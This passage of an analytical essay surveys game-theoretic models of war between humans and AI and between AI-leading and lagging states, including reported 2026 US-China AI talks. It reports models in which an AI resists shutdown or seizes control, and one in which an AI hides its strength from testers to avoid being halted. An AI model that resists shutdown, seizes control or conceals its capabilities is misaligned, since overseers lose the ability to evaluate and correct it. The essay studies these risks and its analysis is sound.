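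The shutdown risk also stays the same whatever the humans choose, so even an AI they trust faces it. If trust meant that humans would never shut the AI down, cooperating would be worth 10 when *γ* is 0.9, and seizing control would be worth at most 9. Even an AI indifferent to human welfare would then have no reason to fight, because seizing control in Saklakov's model protects the AI from shutdown but brings it no extra resources. In Salib and Goldstein's game, by contrast, the attacker takes what its opponent had. An AI that wanted those resources might fight even if nobody threatened it.

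The claim that most AIs would resist shutdown rests on a theorem about goals picked at random. Developers do not pick goals at random, although they cannot yet choose them precisely. The model represents a well-behaved AI by giving it an enormous penalty for fighting, which assumes that developers have already solved the hardest problem, making an AI behave well. It also includes only one AI and one human authority, and each knows the other's incentives.

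In a comment on *A framework for thinking about AI power seeking*, a reader raises a broader objection to the usual argument for an AI takeover. If powerful agents with different values always had reason to seize power from each other, conquest would be far more common among people and states than it is. But the comparison is weaker if one agent is growing much faster than the rest.

### Retaliation

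Nuclear weapons let a weak state punish a much stronger one, but humans may have no equivalent against an AI. Mohseni measures the harm humans can do as a share of what the AI can produce. If humans can destroy 1 unit of output, they can destroy a fifth of what an AI makes when it produces 5 units, but only a fiftieth when it produces 50. Once the AI no longer needs human labour or infrastructure, the threat of such harm is the only leverage humans have left.

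Goldstein notes that an AI might also have no cities or civilians to protect, so humans would have no AI population to spare in return for the AI sparing theirs. Its data centres might even stand inside human cities. In his example, each side gets a payoff of 0.4 if both limit the war and 0.1 if neither does. A side that limits the war alone gets nothing, and its opponent gets 0.3. Each side should therefore limit the war only if it thinks the other is more likely than not to do the same. States can rely on customs such as not using nuclear weapons, but humans and AI would have no shared history of restraint.

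An early AI that humans can switch off has no power to retaliate. An AI strong enough to ignore humans might have little reason to attack them, unless it wanted the land, energy and materials they use. The danger of an attack is therefore greatest in between, when the AI has some chance of winning and humans still have some chance of stopping it.

### Promises

States can at least sign treaties that they would suffer for breaking. Salib and Goldstein argue that humans could not credibly promise never to shut an AI down, because they could repeal that protection whenever a better system came along. Humans and an AI also could not simply contract not to destroy each other, because after a breach there would be nobody left to sue.

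They propose letting AI systems own property and make small, ordinary contracts, such as computing power in exchange for medical research. In their game, if this trade raised the value of peace above 5,000 for each side, attacking a peaceful partner would no longer be the better choice. Mutual attack would still be an equilibrium, so peace would still require each side to expect it from the other. Mohseni replies that trade protects humans only while the AI needs something from them. If humans needed a tenth of all resources to be as well off as before AI, their cooperation would have to account for more than a tenth of the AI's output.

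Mohseni also finds that humans may halt an AI's development even when both sides would gain from continuing, because the AI cannot promise to share the gains later. A device binding the AI to such a promise would solve this, but humans would have to build it while they could still halt development.

AI systems might find it easier than governments do to make binding promises to each other. Center on Long-Term Risk's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* starts from a branch of game theory in which players can condition their choices on each other's programs. Governments cannot show rivals their future decisions in that way.

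### Visible intentions

Humans own an AI's hardware and can test the system as often as they like, so they can inspect it far more closely than spies can inspect a foreign laboratory. But Saklakov argues that working out whether an advanced AI would gain by fighting could require more computation than anyone can perform. Mohseni adds that if humans halt every AI they find to be highly capable, even a well-meaning one has a reason to seem weaker than it is. A reassuring test result would then be poor evidence of the AI's strength, and an AI that hides its strength isn't necessarily hostile.

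Even without a shift in power, humans and AI might fight because they disagree about their chances of winning, as Strongland and Weakville did. Goldstein expects such disagreements because humans and AI have never fought a war and many people may not believe that an AI could be an opponent.

An AI could probably predict its owners better than they could predict it, because the law lets them delete it and they are known to replace old models. Humans might attack because they were unsure what the AI would do, while the AI might attack because it expected them to delete or replace it.

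## What would weaken each side's reason to strike?

The laggard fears what the leader would do with a decisive strategic advantage, while the leader fears losing its lead to a rival that might then turn on it. A measure that reassures one side may therefore have no effect on the other, or may even alarm it.

### Promises a dominant leader could break

Patell and Guest ask how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not threaten their survival, even if AI gave it the power to do so. They call this strategy restraint. But an aggressive government also has good reason to appear restrained until it is strong enough to threaten its rivals openly.

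A leader can't reassure the laggard by making a large sacrifice, because an aggressive leader would sacrifice even more than a restrained one. Suppose dominating the laggard is worth 20 to an aggressive leader and nothing to a restrained one, and a preventive war by the laggard would leave either leader worse off by 8. If a sacrifice would prevent the war, a restrained leader would give up to 8. An aggressive leader would give up to 28, because it would avoid the war and gain dominance later.

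A penalty that applies only if the leader breaks its word is more useful, but in this example it has to be at least 20. The usual penalty for breaking a public promise is damage to the leader's reputation. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary if the country gained from it, and other governments could do little to a dominant state.

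They also suggest giving Congress more control over first strikes. A 2014 bill, which never became law, shows how a government might get around such a rule. It covered combat operations involving members of the armed forces that lasted more than a week, or that the president expected to last that long. A strike with AI-designed weapons might be over in hours and involve no soldiers. Such laws would give officials a chance to object but would not stop a determined government.

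### Promises that would be harder to break

Some of Patell and Guest's more speculative ideas do not depend on anyone being able to punish the leader afterwards. In one, the United States could keep many of its AI chips in a foreign country and use them remotely. If it attacked a rival, the host could seize or destroy the chips. To avoid this, the United States would have to capture the chips at the same moment it struck its rival. But for the threat to deter an attack, the chips would have to make up a large share of its computing power, and a state that had won lasting dominance could replace them.

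A penalty could also be automatic, such as a switch that cuts the power to military data centres if sensors detect an American first strike. Similarly, under the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, United Nations sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. But the leader could build new systems without the switch, and an enemy could fake the signal that triggers it.

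"Active shields" are weapons that can fire only in response to aggression, or only within a set area, so they would remove the ability to attack instead of punishing attacks. The area limit is easier to build, because a weapon can detect its location more reliably than it can identify who started a war. Rivals would still need to know that the shields made up most of the arsenal and that the leader was not building unrestricted weapons elsewhere.

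In principle, these ideas overcome the objection that a dominant state can break any promise. But the technology is immature, and Patell and Guest think the United States is very unlikely to accept such limits today.

### AI systems that refuse, and benefits that last

The leader could also build AI systems that refuse to help subdue other countries. Developers already write model specifications, documents that set out how an AI should behave, and Patell and Guest propose adding respect for other states' sovereignty to them. If the systems always followed that rule, the leader could not use them for conquest.

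No developer can guarantee such obedience yet. Users regularly get AI systems to do things the developers forbade, and anyone who holds a model's parameters can cheaply remove its refusals. The restriction would also have to carry over when the AI helped build its successor. If every generation passed it on even when told not to, people might be unable to correct mistakes in the AI's goals. Even an AI that never broke the rule could make scientific discoveries that engineers later turned into weapons. For now, a sovereignty clause would be a modest signal of intent, because the leader could remove it in private.

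Shared benefits make peace more valuable to the laggard. The leader might use its AI to eradicate diseases, for example. Patell and Guest think diplomats could stress such common gains. By Fearon's reasoning, the laggard can count only on what it has already received. The leader can't take back a published cure, but it can cut off access to an AI service next year. So the most reliable gifts are those that permanently transfer knowledge, and these may also help the laggard catch up.

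### Why partial reassurance might be enough

The laggard may doubt that superintelligence is decisive, that the leader will get it, or that the leader would use it to dominate others. Patell and Guest argue that these doubts make restraint more practical, because the leader only has to keep the laggard's fear below the level at which it would attack.

In the earlier example about intelligence reports, the laggard attacks if it thinks domination is more than 60% likely. If it estimates a 90% chance that superintelligence is decisive, a 90% chance that the leader gets it and an 80% chance that the leader would abuse it, domination is about 65% likely, and the laggard attacks. If it lowers only the chance of abuse, to 70%, domination is about 57% likely, and it waits.

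An assurance may only need to last until the laggard expects to catch up, so if that is five years away, five years of protection would be enough. But a laggard certain of the leader's hostility would need a guarantee that nobody can currently offer.

### What would calm the leader

Better security against theft would ease the leader's main fear, that its rival will copy its work. In the earlier example, a leader with a 70% chance of winning a war did better to wait if it thought its lead was more than about 47% likely to widen. If stronger security raised its estimate from 40% to 60%, it would no longer have a reason to attack. Security would not help against a rival that was catching up through its own research.

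The leader might also accept the laggard catching up if it trusted the laggard not to exploit the change. Patell and Guest leave open how countries other than the United States could show restraint. China could in theory adopt active shields or keep chips abroad, but some American methods would not work as well there. China's legislature does not act as an independent check on its leaders. Chinese developers also publish many of their models, so China's armed forces could remove any safeguards from those models.

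A leader probably needs less reassurance than a laggard. Copying alone would let China catch up with the United States but not overtake it, and the American nuclear deterrent would still protect the country. The leader would still worry about disputes below the nuclear threshold, so a promise about Taiwan might reassure Washington more than a promise about AI.

### Denial, punishment and reassurance

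In his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, Mueller sorts the ways to avert an attack into denial, punishment and reassurance. Denial makes an attack look unlikely to succeed. To achieve it, a state can harden, hide or duplicate its facilities, or even destroy its rival's means of attack. Punishment threatens retaliation. Reassurance makes peace more attractive, for instance through openness or shared technology.

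The threat of retaliation probably deters a leader more than a laggard. A leader that wants to protect a comfortable position would lose more in a war and has less to fear if peace holds. In the example above, if expected retaliation made an attack a third more damaging to the laggard, its threshold for attacking would rise from 60% to 80%, but a laggard that was sure it would lose its independence would still attack.

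RAND's Michael Mazarr relies mainly on denial and reassurance. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, he proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes. Each would also track the other's progress closely and invest enough to avoid falling far behind. His central measure is resilience, which means spreading out and defending AI facilities and preparing society for cyberattacks, engineered diseases and other harm from AI.

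Mazarr argues that MAIM reverses the logic of nuclear deterrence, which kept the peace in the Cold War because neither side could disarm the other with a first strike. MAIM instead depends on each side being able to disable the other's AI. His plan would suit either the leader or the laggard, since a state that can absorb an attack has less reason to launch one out of fear.

However, it depends on his expectation that superintelligence will arrive gradually and unevenly, so no single moment will give one state control. If he is right, the motive for preventive war is already weak. But if one breakthrough could give a state control, a promise not to attack would be worth little, and he accepts that such a breakthrough could change how both governments think.

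Frelinger and Mueller's AGI Rideout strategy is meant to work without assuming either possibility. It aims to prevent disaster whatever course AI takes, rather than to win or slow the race. It calls for resilience and for ways to counter a rival's AI-enabled weapons. These countermeasures would help a state that had fallen behind. If they lowered the chance that superintelligence is decisive from 90% to 80%, the risk of domination in the example would fall from 65% to about 58%, and the laggard would wait.

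### Where the measures conflict

Hardening data centres protects the leader once the work is finished, but until then it gives the laggard a reason to strike early. If stronger defences cut an attack's chance of success from 50% to 20%, the laggard in the example would never find it worthwhile to attack. A leader that wants to harden should therefore do it before its rival is alarmed. Chinese scepticism about superintelligence may make this a relatively safe time to start.

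Mazarr asks for both openness and concealment, but the two conflict. Openness can show a rival where to strike, while hiding data centres makes it harder to convince the rival that there is no secret project.

Measures that calm the leader can also alarm the laggard:

- Better security against theft takes away the laggard's peaceful way of keeping up, along with much of its view of the leader's progress.
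- Chips kept abroad would reassure the laggard, but they might expose the leader's models to theft.
- A missile defence built to ride out an attack could also protect a state that struck first.

Patell and Guest warn that even announcing restraint could backfire, because new rules for secret AI weapons programmes might lead rivals to think such weapons are close.

### Where talks between Washington and Beijing stand

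The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to discuss the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to both governments' announcements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Washington calls the talks the Super Intelligence Dialogue, using Trump's preferred term for AI of any kind, and Beijing calls them the AI Dialogue.

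In November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said that work on the dialogue had begun, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. He expected the two countries to compare how they test advanced models before release. The incident channel could prevent a mistaken pre-emptive attack, for example if one country's AI escaped human control and broke into the other's networks, but it would not address the laggard's fear of domination.

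Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed AI should not launch major military operations without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). No written statement from the talks included the agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. China's account mentioned keeping AI under human control but named no limits on military systems, according to the Czech report *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. The same report says Xi and President Joe Biden agreed in 2024 that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

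The new understanding might discourage automated launch decisions in a crisis. It would not restrain a preventive attack, which a human leader would order.

The US government has kept its chip restrictions during the talks and tightened them in the week of the Shenzhen meeting. Bessent said that American laboratories had to keep their lead, and he thought China was probably many years behind in making its own chips. If Washington believes this, it has less reason to attack, but Beijing has more reason to fear being left behind.

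On 1 December the Pentagon's policy chief, Elbridge Colby, denied that the United States was "pursuing the strangulation of China", according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). He also insisted on a favourable balance of power in the Indo-Pacific. Patell and Guest call private assurances cheap talk because giving them requires no sacrifice, and Colby's public statement required little. They think regular contact still provides some evidence of a government's aims, and the two countries' armed forces held talks on crisis communication and unsafe encounters in November.

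Trump and Xi plan to meet again in Miami on 14 and 15 December, with AI regulation among the reported topics, according to *Trump-Xi-Gipfel in Miami* (2026). Trump has said he opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, so an agreement that allows foreign inspectors is unlikely for now.

### What verification would need

A promise not to attack each other's AI programmes would not require inspecting laboratories. But each side would need to be able to trace covert sabotage, or the other could break the promise unnoticed. Mazarr's plan includes better tracing of attacks.

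A promise not to build threatening AI would be much harder to check. Patell and Guest explain that a rival would need to know that the leader's known systems could not or would not help to subdue it, and that the leader had no secret ones. Testing a model once would not be enough, because its owner could remove the safeguards afterward. Inspectors would have to confirm that the model in use was the one they had tested, and the leader would want to hide how it had built the model. Ruling out secret systems would mean tracking large numbers of chips across the whole country. Devices built into the chips might enforce some limits, but they could take several years to develop.

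Vaynman and Volpe, in their chapter for Kreps and colleagues, think conventional arms control would fail because military and civilian AI are often identical, which would make inspections too intrusive. They propose a "cartel" of leading states and companies that would make military AI distinguishable from civilian AI, for example through watermarks or separate hardware. Companies might join to win government contracts or keep access to markets.

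Such labels could reduce the danger of mistaking a commercial data centre for a weapons project. They would do less to ease the laggard's main fear, that the leader will gain a decisive advantage, because an AI built for civilian research could still provide one. An agreement that addressed this fear would also have to cover the most capable civilian systems, which companies have the strongest commercial reasons to keep secret.
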